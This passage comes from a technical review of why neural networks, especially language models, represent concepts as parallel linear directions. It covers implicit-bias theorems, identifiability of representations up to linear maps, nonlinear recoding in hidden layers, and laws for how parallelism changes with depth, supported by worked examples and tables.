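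Jiang and colleagues also prove a version in which the activations train together with the unembedding vectors. In a simplified case, with two vectors u and v and the loss exp(−u·v), each update adds a small multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. The sum u + v grows without changing direction, while the difference u − v shrinks, so both vectors end up pointing along the sum. In the full version, u corresponds to the difference between the female and male activations and v to a gender step between words. The proof assumes that the vectors start out perpendicular, with equal lengths on each side, which is nearly true of random vectors in many dimensions.

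If gradient descent aligns the word-side and context-side directions by itself, steering doesn't need Park and colleagues' special inner product, and the difference between two unembedding vectors could serve directly as a steering vector.

### Near-perfect directions in simulation

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated random dependency graphs, sampled combinations of concepts, hid some of the values, and trained the lookup tables to predict the full combination. They then measured the average cosine similarity among a concept's unembedding steps, among its activation steps, and between the two kinds.

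| Setting | Concepts | Unembedding steps | Activation steps | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contexts | 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| All contexts | 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| All contexts, Adam optimiser | 7 | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| At most 50 patterns of hidden concepts | 10 | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| At most 100 patterns of hidden concepts | 10 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| Some concept combinations and contexts missing | 10 | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
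| Some concept combinations and contexts missing | 12 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

When all contexts were available and training used ordinary stochastic gradient descent, every average for three to seven concepts was between 0.971 and 0.997. The concepts in these runs generally depended on one another, so matching the odds could not explain such high values. This is good evidence that implicit bias contributes in the simplified setting.

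Training on a small share of the contexts reduced the alignment only slightly. Ten concepts have 1,024 possible patterns of hidden and visible values, and training on 50 of them still gave a parallelism above 0.94 on both sides. Using fewer dimensions than concepts also had little effect on the alignment.

The last two rows resemble real language most closely, since no language has a word for every combination of its concepts. In those rows, the unembedding steps stayed fairly parallel, but parallelism among the activation steps fell to 0.55. The activation figure matters more to researchers because they attach probes and steering vectors to activations. According to Yang and colleagues' formula, if the classes were four standard deviations apart, a probe moved to a new context would err about 14% of the time at a parallelism of 0.55, compared with 2% at a parallelism of 1. Jiang and colleagues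 suggest that these larger problems may have needed more training, or that the missing combinations created new zero probabilities that made the vectors less parallel.

### Weak alignment in LLaMA-2

The evidence from a real language model is much weaker. Jiang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B on pairs of sentences from the Winograd Schema, a reasoning test in which changing one or two words changes what a pronoun refers to. In one pair, a truck zooms past a school bus "because it was going so fast" in one sentence and "because it was going so slow" in the other. For each pair, they compared the difference between the model's activations for the two sentences with the difference between the unembedding vectors of the changed words.

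The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones. The theorem predicts that the cosine for matching pairs approaches 1, but 0.042 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Matching pairs scored higher, as predicted, which modestly supports the theory. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low values to the complexity of language and to concepts that occupy more than one dimension.

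The pattern was clearer for translation. They took passages from books in two languages, such as French and Spanish, and averaged the differences between the activations. They compared this average with the unembedding directions of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues used. The French–Spanish difference was most similar to the directions for translation between French and Spanish and between related language pairs. Averaging over many passages removes much of the variation specific to one sentence, so this test is more favourable to the theory than the one with single sentence pairs.

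Jiang and colleagues also derive the prediction that two concepts' directions should be perpendicular if the concepts are not connected in the graph and each concept's embedding and unembedding directions match. In LLaMA-2, the unembedding directions of different concepts were almost perpendicular. But Lee and colleagues note that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically around 0.016. The simulations also produced near-right angles between concepts that did depend on each other. The right angles are therefore poor evidence that the model has learned which concepts are unrelated.

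### From two contexts to a whole training set

The implicit-bias theorems cover one concept at a time. They assume one context that fixes the concept as on and one that fixes it as off, both leaving every other concept open. A real training set contains many kinds of context, which can interfere with each other. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three concepts in which the learner trains only on contexts about the first two. Steps that change the second concept become parallel among tokens that share a value of the first, but not between tokens with different values of it. In their simulations, training on a wider range of contexts separates the two concepts.

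Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, proved a maximum-margin result for an unembedding trained by gradient descent on a whole training set, with activations held fixed. In such a set, the same context can recur with different next tokens, and most tokens never follow it. The unembedding learns two components. One settles at finite values that reproduce the log-odds among the tokens that do follow each context. The other grows without limit, and its direction approaches the one with the largest margin between those tokens and the rest. So the two mechanisms that Jiang and colleagues describe can operate together in one solution.

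However, this proof has demanding conditions. Thrampoulidis shows that they hold when the activations have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, but a language model has thousands of dimensions and far more contexts. The proof also gives the limit of the whole unembedding matrix, but it doesn't show that the matrix's concept steps are parallel.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to activations and unembedding vectors that train together, using very weak regularisation as a stand-in for very long training. When there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, the growing part of each activation depends only on which tokens ever follow the context, not on how often they do. The activations for two contexts that are both followed by "king" and "queen" therefore end up pointing the same way, even if "king" is nine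 times as likely as "queen" after one context and the reverse is true after the other. The finite part of each activation still stores this difference, but its share of the activation shrinks towards zero.

This result lets us check whether the steps remain parallel when all the contexts are present. In the table below, each context fixes a single concept, and a 1 marks each word that can follow it.

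| Word | Royal | Common | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| queen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| man | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we subtract each column's average and apply a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into independent patterns ordered by strength, we are left with two patterns, royalty and gender. The resulting word vectors form a rectangle, so parallelism is 1.

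If we add the four contexts that fix both concepts, each of which allows only one word, the decomposition gains a third pattern, the XOR coordinate (royalty times gender). Royalty and gender each have strength √3, and the product has strength 1. In Zhao and colleagues' solution, a pattern's squared size in the word vectors is proportional to its strength, so the ratio ν is 1/√3, or 0.58, and parallelism falls to about 0.27.

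This calculation raises a doubt about the simulations. In the main runs, Jiang and colleagues gave the vectors exactly as many dimensions as there were concepts, which left no spare dimensions for products of concepts. Their additional runs used even fewer dimensions. Some of the near-perfect parallelism may therefore come from the narrow space instead of the loss. The calculation isn't conclusive, because it describes a limit that the simulations may not have approached. Repeating the simulations with more dimensions than concepts would test this directly.

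### Tokens that reveal less than everything

The assumption that every combination of concepts has its own token is unrealistic. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens, which is enough to cover every combination of only 14 binary concepts. The 27 concepts in the experiments would need 134 million. Many tokens also have several meanings, and others are fragments of words.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop this assumption. They require only that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts, with some error ε. If the network has learned the true probabilities and its unembedding vectors are varied enough, then the final activation is approximately

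f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b,

where log p(c | x) lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts given the context, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The formula is exact when ε is zero.

Next-token training leads to parallel steps between activations when concepts, such as royalty and gender, are independent given the context. The log-probability of a combination is then a royalty term plus a gender term. Raising the probability of "female" from 10% to 90% therefore moves the activation by the same vector, however likely royalty is in that context. If the concepts remain dependent, the log-probabilities don't split this way, and the step can vary. Liu and colleagues obtain parallel steps more generally for contexts that almost completely determine the concepts.

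When ε is above zero, the approximation also requires a set of tokens that carry nearly the same information about the concepts, and the set must have one more token than the activation has dimensions. "King" and "queen" could not both belong to it, because they indicate opposite genders. Liu and colleagues consider the condition mild, since many tokens can express the same concept, but it seems strong for a model with thousands of dimensions, which would need thousands of such tokens.

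They tested a consequence of the theorem on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. For each of the 27 concepts, they compared the activation steps with the weights of a linear classifier. Each classifier's weights aligned much more with the steps for its own concept than with those for other concepts. But they had fitted the classifiers to the same word pairs that supplied the steps, so some agreement was expected. In their simulations, linear classification improved as the observed text revealed more about the concepts. This fits the theory, but it measures how well the concepts can be decoded, not whether their steps are parallel.

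Next-token training may also favour directions that don't match any named concept. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, applied the same decomposition to sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…". The strongest pattern separated plants from animals. The next strongest separated mammals from other animals, but it also separated plant descriptions about growing roots from those about reproducing by pollen. "Mammal" corresponded to a combination of signs on two patterns, and "feline" to one on three. The loss may therefore explain why networks use directions without guaranteeing one for each human concept.

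### How much architecture is left in the theory?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure doesn't depend on the choice of architecture. Their theorems show that residual connections are unnecessary in the idealised setup, since it has no layers, but not that every network will find the same solution. Gradient descent moves each vector in a lookup table directly, but in a network it changes weights that many contexts share, so one update moves many activations at once. The architecture determines how they move together, so it may affect which of several equally good solutions training reaches. Yang and colleagues study the training dynamics of deep networks, which the lookup tables leave out.

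Some evidence suggests a lookup table can still approximate a transformer well. Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on simplified children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its lowest possible value. The angles between the transformer's vectors closely resembled the angles between freely movable vectors trained on the same data, as well as the angles the theory predicted from the data alone. A 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories showed a similar pattern. However, these tests were small, and the four-layer model had more dimensions (128) than tokens (104), while LLaMA-2 has about eight tokens per dimension. Transformers also have residual connections, so we can't tell from this match what would happen without them.

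The setup also keeps one part of the architecture, the inner product between the activation and the unembedding vector. Both of Jiang and colleagues' mechanisms depend on it. The log-odds are linear in the gender step only because the scores are, and the hidden classification problem has a linear classifier for the same reason. Lee and colleagues describe even softmax and cross-entropy as "architectural choices". Whether the readout counts as part of the objective is partly a matter of definition, but these proofs would fail if it were nonlinear. Saurez and colleagues accordingly treat the linear map as the cause.

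These theorems cover only the final activation, but the loss's effect on earlier layers can be measured during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 linguistic properties, such as part of speech and named-entity type, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. At each checkpoint and layer, they fitted a linear probe and measured how much of the next-token loss gradient lay in the subspace that the probe used. They compared this share with that of a random subspace of the same size. For example, 16 of 2,048 dimensions would capture about 0.8% of the squared gradient by chance, so a share of 3.1% would be a fourfold concentration. They also subtracted the concentration for a control probe trained on random labels, to remove the effect of memorised words.

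The first clear peak in this concentration came before decoding improved fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the 410-million-parameter model and 9 of the 12 in the 1-billion-parameter model. For the properties with discrete labels, most peaks fell between steps 64 and 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The concentration later fell for some properties while decoding stayed good, and it rose again for others.

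The order of events supports the idea that next-token prediction helps to create linearly decodable concepts, including in layers that the theorems don't cover. But this evidence is correlational, and the experiment doesn't measure whether a concept's direction is constant across contexts. It also can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the architecture, because the gradient reaches each layer by passing backwards through Pythia's later layers, including their residual connections and linear maps.

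## Do all equally good predictors share the same linear structure?

The next-token loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to each token, so two models that assign the same probabilities after every text have the same loss, however different their activations are. If one of them encoded gender as a direction and the other didn't, the loss would allow linear structure but not require it. Something else, such as the architecture or the implicit bias of gradient descent, would then have to explain why trained models have it.

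### Same predictions, different angles

Take again the model with one coordinate for royalty and one for gender. Multiply every final activation by a matrix A and every unembedding vector by the inverse transpose of A, where

A = [1 1; 0 1] and A⁻ᵀ = [1 0; −1 1], with a semicolon between rows.

An activation (a, b) becomes (a + b, b), and an unembedding vector (a, b) becomes (a, b − a). The activation for "Long live the" changes from (2, −0.5) to (1.5, −0.5).

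| Word | Unembedding vector before | Unembedding vector after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, −1) | (2, −3) | 4.5 |
| queen | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 3.5 |
| man | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| woman | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.5 |

The scores stay the same for any invertible A, because A and its inverse cancel in the inner product. Parallel steps also stay parallel. "Queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" both remain (0, 2), and the two royalty steps both change from (2, 0) to (2, −2).

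The angle between the gender and royalty steps does change, from 90 degrees to 135. The steering vector for gender was (0, 1), parallel to the gender step between words, but is now (1, 1), 45 degrees from that step. So predictions alone can't explain why different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions in LLaMA-2, or why the word-side and context-side directions matched in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows more generally that optimal next-token prediction determines the final activation at best up to an invertible linear map.

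### When a linear map is the only freedom

Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2021 that two models with identical predictions can differ only by such a map if they have the same number of dimensions, d, and one of them meets a diversity condition. That model's final activations must span all d dimensions, and so must the differences between the unembedding vector of a reference token, which can be any token, and those of all the other tokens.

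The proof is short. Identical probabilities mean identical log-odds between each token and the reference, so the inner product of the activation with each difference is the same in both models. Choose d tokens whose differences are linearly independent in the diverse model, and make those differences the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ hold the other model's differences for the same tokens. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every text x, which gives

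f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x).

The same matrix relates the two activations for every text. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, point out that the two networks can have different architectures and numbers of layers. So if a transformer and a network without residual connections made identical predictions and met these conditions, steps that are exactly parallel in one network's final layer would also be parallel in the other's. This strongly supports the training-objective account, but only for the final layer.

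### All or none

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, drop both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. They still assume that the models share a vocabulary and compute scores as inner products of activations and unembedding vectors.

Without diversity, part of an activation may be perpendicular to every difference between unembedding vectors. That part adds the same amount to every token's score, so softmax cancels it. Similarly, part of an unembedding difference may be perpendicular to every activation. Marconato and colleagues remove these parts and prove that two models have the same next-token distribution if and only if compatible invertible linear maps relate the parts that remain. Such models must have the same number of remaining dimensions, even if one has 2,000 dimensions in total and the other 4,000.

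They then define linear properties in terms of a text followed by a question. For example, the text s could be "All roads lead to Rome" and the question q "What is the written language?" The model represents the question linearly if

f(s, q) = A_q f(s) + a_q

for every text s, at least in the dimensions that matter for the answers. They call this relational linearity. If it holds, a linear probe on f(s) can reproduce the probabilities that the model would give to the possible answers. Relational linearity also implies that certain subspaces carry the information needed for the answer. Under further conditions, it allows steering that changes the answer to one question and leaves the others alone.

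The main theorem is that relational linearity holds in all or none of the models with a given next-token distribution, provided that the dimensions involved affect the predictions. The reason is simplest when a single invertible matrix B relates the models, so that f = Bf′. Substituting this into the equation gives

f′(s, q) = B⁻¹A_qB f′(s) + B⁻¹a_q,

which has the same form with a different matrix. The corresponding probing and subspace properties follow from it.

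For parallelism, the condition on the predictions is explicit. Within the dimensions that affect predictions, two steps are parallel exactly when the log-odds of one word pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other pair in every context. (The multiple may be negative, whereas Park and colleagues require a positive one.)

Under the theorem, a linear property may also be absent from every equally good predictor. After the chess commentary "White sacrificed the", "queen" is far more likely than "king", because no player can sacrifice a king. The odds of "woman" against "man" don't shift to match. A model that reproduced these odds could not have a step from "king" to "queen" exactly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", whatever its architecture. Whether the steps are parallel depends on the regularities in the text, so Marconato and colleagues present their result as a possible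 explanation of why linear properties are common across models, not of how they arise.

### Coordinates that softmax ignores

The same paper gives a counterexample in which diversity does not hold. The model has two dimensions and three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Subtracting the first vector from the others leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which span only the second dimension. The first coordinate of an activation adds equally to all three scores, so changing it does not affect the predictions. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave to that coordinate, a change that no linear map can undo. A linear property that depends on such a coordinate can therefore hold in one model and fail in another with identical predictions.

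Large vocabularies make this failure less likely. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than it has dimensions, and conclude that it easily satisfies diversity. The count alone doesn't guarantee this, since the counterexample also has more tokens than dimensions. But it would be surprising if there were a direction along which 50,000 trained vectors didn't differ at all. A more realistic worry is that they barely differ along some direction, because changes along it would then barely affect the loss.

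Trained models seem to vary less than the theorem allows. Researchers often see parallel steps when they plot activations or unembedding vectors along the directions of greatest variance. Large distortions in the ignored dimensions would dominate these plots and hide the parallel steps. Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions are small in practice, either because the models happen to be diverse or because the training algorithm or architecture makes such solutions more likely.

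### Almost the same predictions

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that models can make nearly identical predictions without sharing the same linear structure. They measure the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Cross-entropy training minimises this divergence between the data and the model.

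In their construction, each input's activation points closest to the unembedding vector of its correct label. A second model swaps the positions of some labels and moves the activations to match. As the unembedding vectors grow longer, both models become nearly certain of the correct label. Increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. But lengthening the vectors didn't change the activations, and the average canonical correlation between the two models' activations, which is 1 when they are linearly related, stayed at about 0.001.

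The remaining differences are in the odds between labels to which both models assign almost zero probability. Jiang and colleagues' log-odds theorem depends on these odds, but the loss hardly constrains them, so in practice much of the linear structure has to come from implicit bias.

A test with real images is less conclusive. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional activations on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. In one run, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a canonical correlation of 0.55. But the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so the runs predicted differently despite their similar losses. In a separate synthetic task, wider networks were more alike in both predictions and activations, which suggests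 that these differences may shrink with size.

In the 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues show that models with similar scores before softmax have nearly linearly related activations. A small KL divergence between the models' predictions guarantees similar scores only if no token's probability is too close to zero. If the lowest probability is τ, the squared distance between the scores is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

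This matters for distillation, which trains a "student" network to copy a "teacher". In an experiment on images, students that matched the teacher's scores preserved its linearly decodable concepts much better than students trained to minimise KL divergence. A probe may therefore fail on a distilled copy that makes nearly the same predictions.

### A hidden layer can use a different code

All these results concern the activation that enters the final linear map and softmax. At a hidden layer, the later layers can undo a nonlinear change to the activation. Suppose the earlier layers produce h and the later layers compute G(h). If the earlier layers instead produce φ(h), where φ is invertible, and the later layers apply the inverse of φ before G, every prediction stays the same.

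In this example, the scrambled code keeps royalty as its first coordinate but replaces gender with royalty times gender.

| Word | Ordinary code (royalty, gender) | Scrambled code | Sum of scrambled coordinates | Size of the sum, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1, female |
| king | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 | −1, male |
| woman | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −2 | 1, female |
| man | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1, male |

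No linear probe can decode gender from the scrambled code, and the two gender steps point in opposite directions, so parallelism is −1. Yet the next layer can recover gender exactly with two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One neuron takes the sum as its input, and the other takes the negative of the sum. Adding their outputs and subtracting 1 gives the last column. The final activation can then be perfectly linear, with the same loss as before.

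*Representation biases* (2025) points out that homomorphic encryption is an extreme case of such recoding. It lets a computer perform arbitrary calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted version of the correct intermediate result, so a system can compute systematically with contents that no simple probe could read.

Even when the next layer is linear, it does not fully determine the geometry of the activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two linear layers, W₁ followed by W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing these layers with QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ gives the same outputs. Braun and colleagues took a network that classified hierarchically organized items and arranged its hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, using this freedom and the further freedom that task-irrelevant input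 directions provide. The network still solved the task perfectly. The labels remained linearly decodable because the second layer was linear, but distances between the items' activations no longer reflected the hierarchy.

If the weights must also be as small as possible, the task and data determine the hidden geometry up to rotations and reflections. Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights favours task-specific geometry, whereas robustness to noise in the inputs does not. This fits Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, in which weight decay made activations more linear.

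### How freely can real networks recode?

The scrambled code works only if the earlier layers can produce it and the next layer has enough spare neurons to undo it. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that networks often lack this capacity. For many ReLU architectures, any two typical networks that compute the same function have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. However, the theorem assumes that the two networks agree on all possible inputs, whereas training only constrains their outputs on the training data. It also covers only plain ReLU networks, which lack attention.

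Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that the hidden activations of two optimally trained models approximately match up to a rotation, reflection and shift. This holds if training determines the network's outputs and the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. The error is at most proportional to √(2L + L²), which is 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%, so the guarantee weakens quickly. In the scrambled example, recovering the ordinary code stretches some distances between words and shrinks others by a factor of 1.41.

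Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure but cite evidence that common regularisation methods keep it low. Their theorem also concerns agreement between models, not linearity. It would still hold if every training run bent a concept into the same curve, even though the concept would then have no constant direction.

### Which recodings count as the same representation?

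If every invertible recoding counted as the same representation, no hidden layer could be called linear, because the scrambled code would describe the layer as well as the ordinary one. Yao and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about linearity must state which recodings it treats as equivalent. The claim must also specify the kind of object it describes (such as a steering vector or a probe), how that object is produced, and what property the object is supposed to have.

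| Recodings treated as equivalent | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Exactly parallel steps, dimensions of subspaces | Angles, lengths |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, plus a shift | Also angles and cosine similarities | Lengths |
| Rotations and reflections, plus a shift | Also distances and the size of a steering vector | Individual coordinates |

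Exact parallelism is therefore meaningful under all three choices, but a measured parallelism of 0.6 is meaningful only under the two stricter ones. A claim that holds under more recodings depends less on the coordinates used to describe the representation.

The architecture sets a minimum for which representations researchers must count as equivalent. In an attention layer, one matrix turns activations into queries and another turns them into keys, and the queries and keys affect the output only through their inner products. Multiplying the keys by an invertible matrix and the queries by its inverse transpose therefore leaves the output unchanged, but it can change the cosine similarity between keys. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate of every key by 10, and dividing that of every query by 10, lowers it to 0.10. Rotary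 position encoding, a common way of marking word order in attention, restricts these changes but still allows cosines to vary.

This matters in practice for KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues point out that it could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. The change to queries and keys doesn't alter the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject claims about angles between activations read there.

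Someone who monitors a single deployed model could reply that its geometry is a fact about that model, even if other weights could compute the same function. Yao and colleagues agree, but argue that anyone who attributes the geometry to more than that one set of weights must first show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs.

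## Why would layers far from the output be linear too?

The theorems on next-token training constrain only the activation that enters the final linear map. Earlier layers could encode concepts nonlinearly, yet probes and steering tend to work best in middle layers. Yang and colleagues propose that the inputs and the training targets each have their own degree of parallelism, and that gradient descent moves the activations from one towards the other in even steps across the layers. Their solvable model is a deep linear network without residual connections, so in that setting at least, the middle layers can become more linear without them.

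### Signal and interaction

The network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity in between. Each input has two binary properties, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Training minimises the squared error between the network's outputs and target vectors.

Let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average input for each of the four combinations can then be written as

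m + su + cv + scw,

where m, u, v and w are fixed vectors. The step from circle to square is 2(u + w) for red objects and 2(u − w) for blue ones. The vector u is the part of the step that both colours share, and Yang and colleagues call it the signal mode for shape. The vector w is the part that reverses with colour, which they call the interaction mode. It is the XOR coordinate from the royalty example. They also call it noise, though there is nothing random about it.

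As before, the noise ratio ν is the squared length of w divided by that of u, and parallelism is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The inputs have noise ratio νx, the targets have νy, and each hidden layer has its own.

Two assumptions make the model solvable. The vectors m, u, v and w are perpendicular to each other, in the inputs and in the targets, and the final weight matrix always has the best value for the current activations. Each mode then grows independently of the others. With one hidden layer, a small mode grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. Once the mode is large enough for the network to fit that part of the targets, the error shrinks and growth slows down. From then on, the mode's squared size is proportional to the square root of that same product, multiplied by the square root of the training time. The time cancels in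 the ratio of interaction to signal, which leaves a noise ratio of √(νxνy) and a final parallelism of

α = (1 − √(νxνy))/(1 + √(νxνy)).

Suppose νx is 4 and νy is 0.04. Parallelism is then −0.6 in the inputs and 0.92 in the targets. In the inputs, the shape step therefore points in largely opposite directions for red and blue objects. The square root of 4 × 0.04 is 0.4, so the hidden layer has a parallelism of (1 − 0.4)/(1 + 0.4), or about 0.43.

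If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the law gives a parallelism of 1. Separate labels for shape and colour have no interaction, so the law is consistent with earlier proofs that training on such labels leads to perfect parallelism. Real targets may contain some interaction, and then parallelism levels off below 1 however long training lasts.

A linear network can only rescale what is already in its inputs. If no linear probe can read shape from the inputs, none can read it from a hidden layer either. The law therefore explains how a concept's direction becomes consistent across contexts, but not how a network extracts the concept from raw pixels or text.

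### Equal steps from input to target

With more hidden layers, each weight matrix multiplies a mode by some gain. In the model's equations, the squared gains of all the layers grow at the same rate, so layers that start with equal gains keep them equal. The noise ratio therefore changes by the same factor at every hidden layer. At the end of training, the same factor also separates the last hidden layer from the targets. For layer ℓ of a network with L hidden layers, this gives

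ν = νx^(1 − ℓ/(L+1)) × νy^(ℓ/(L+1)).

With νx = 4, νy = 0.04 and three hidden layers, each of the four steps divides the noise ratio by about 3.16. The last column of the table shows how often a shape probe fitted on red objects would misclassify blue ones if the two shapes were always four standard deviations apart.

| Layer | Noise ratio | Parallelism | Error of the transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
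| Input | 4 | −0.60 | 88% |
| Hidden layer 1 | 1.26 | −0.12 | 59% |
| Hidden layer 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 20% |
| Hidden layer 3 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 6% |
| Targets | 0.04 | 0.92 | – |

Parallelism in the last hidden layer reaches 0.78 here, compared with 0.43 in the network with only one hidden layer. Adding layers increases parallelism because the last hidden layer is then relatively closer to the targets, but this works only if the targets are more parallel than the inputs. If we swap the two noise ratios, going from one hidden layer to three lowers the last hidden layer's parallelism from 0.43 to −0.12.

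The even spacing comes from gradient descent. The task alone would allow many other arrangements, as Braun and colleagues showed with their elephant example. Yang and colleagues get even spacing because they assume equal gains from the start. This is therefore another case of implicit bias, and networks with badly unbalanced starting weights needn't follow the law.

Cha, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization in Deep Networks*, reach a similar conclusion for nonlinear networks, again without residual connections. They study how well a linear regression could predict the target from each layer's activations. For a fully connected network that fits its training data, they derive an approximate lower bound on a stand-in for this quantity, and the bound rises from layer to layer. This support is limited because a rising lower bound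 doesn't guarantee that the quantity itself rises, and because the derivation assumes the "neural feature ansatz", a conjectured relation between a layer's weights and the gradients of the output. Their measure also concerns decoding, so it could be high in a layer with low parallelism.

### Small initial weights and early overshoot

In the linear model, the size of the initial weights strongly affects how parallelism changes during training, but not its final value. In the example, the signal mode's early growth rate is about six times the interaction mode's. Small initial weights prolong this early phase, so the signal mode becomes much larger than the interaction mode and parallelism approaches 1. The signal mode's growth then slows while the interaction mode keeps growing, and parallelism falls to its final value.

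Suppose the hidden layer starts with the noise ratio of the inputs, as it roughly does with random weights. If the signal mode starts with a squared size of 1 (in units set by the penalty on the final weights), parallelism peaks at 0.44, barely above its final 0.43. A starting value of 0.01 raises the peak to 0.83, and 0.0001 raises it to 0.995. Parallelism can also stay near 1 for a long time, because each tenfold cut in the initial weights extends that time by roughly the same amount. A network that started from small weights may therefore look perfectly parallel when training stops, even if its final value under the law is much lower.

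The overshoot is one of the less certain predictions because it occurs early in training, when the assumption about the final weight matrix is least realistic. Yang and colleagues ran a simulation in which both weight matrices learned at the same rate. Early in training, parallelism peaked in the simplified model but followed a different curve in the simulation, and the two curves became close only later.

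### What a nonlinearity does to parallel steps

Real networks apply a nonlinearity after most of their linear maps, which tends to make parallel steps less parallel. For example, a layer could have four neurons that compute s + c, s − c, −s + c and −s − c, followed by ReLU.

| Object | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0, 0, −2) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, −2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
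| Blue square | (0, 2, −2, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−2, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

Before ReLU, the step from circle to square is (2, 2, −2, −2) for both colours. After ReLU, it is (2, 0, −2, 0) for red and (0, 2, 0, −2) for blue, so parallelism falls from 1 to 0. A linear probe fitted on all four objects can still separate circles from squares.

This example is extreme. In a very wide layer whose neurons mix shape and colour in random proportions, parallelism would fall from 1 to about 0.47. Yang and colleagues prove that in such layers, the nonlinearity multiplies parallelism by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers ReLU, its leaky variants (which shrink negative values instead of removing them) and erf, an S-shaped function.

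The nonlinearity also affects what the network learns. With erf, the final parallelism before the nonlinearity stays close to the linear law if regularisation is weak and the slope is gentle. With ReLU, it depends much more on the inputs and less on the targets. If the targets have no interaction, a linear network always reaches a parallelism of 1. When shape and colour are equally strong, a ReLU network with one hidden layer does so only if νx is at most 1. At νx = 4, its parallelism settles at about −0.08, and it approaches −1 as νx grows further.

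A ReLU neuron passes on a gradient only for inputs that switch it on. Which neurons are on depends on the combination of shape and colour, so the gradient contains an interaction between shape and colour even when the targets don't. If the inputs also have a strong interaction, the two reinforce each other. This may explain why Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi found in 2024 that networks with tanh, an S-shaped function, often had more parallel activations than networks with ReLU.

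### Which tests had residual connections?

The linear laws match simulations of linear networks, as expected. Yang and colleagues also tested some of their predictions on nonlinear networks, most of which had residual connections.

| Network | Residual connections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network, synthetic data | No | Errors of transferred probes followed the formula based on parallelism |
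| Small convolutional network, 3dshapes images | No | Parallelism rose and fell during training, and levelled off below 1 |
| Small ResNets, 3dshapes images | Yes | Parallelism rose with depth, and its peak fell as initial weights grew |
| DINOv3, 3dshapes images | Yes | Parallelism rose across layers; removing a nonlinearity raised or preserved it at every layer |
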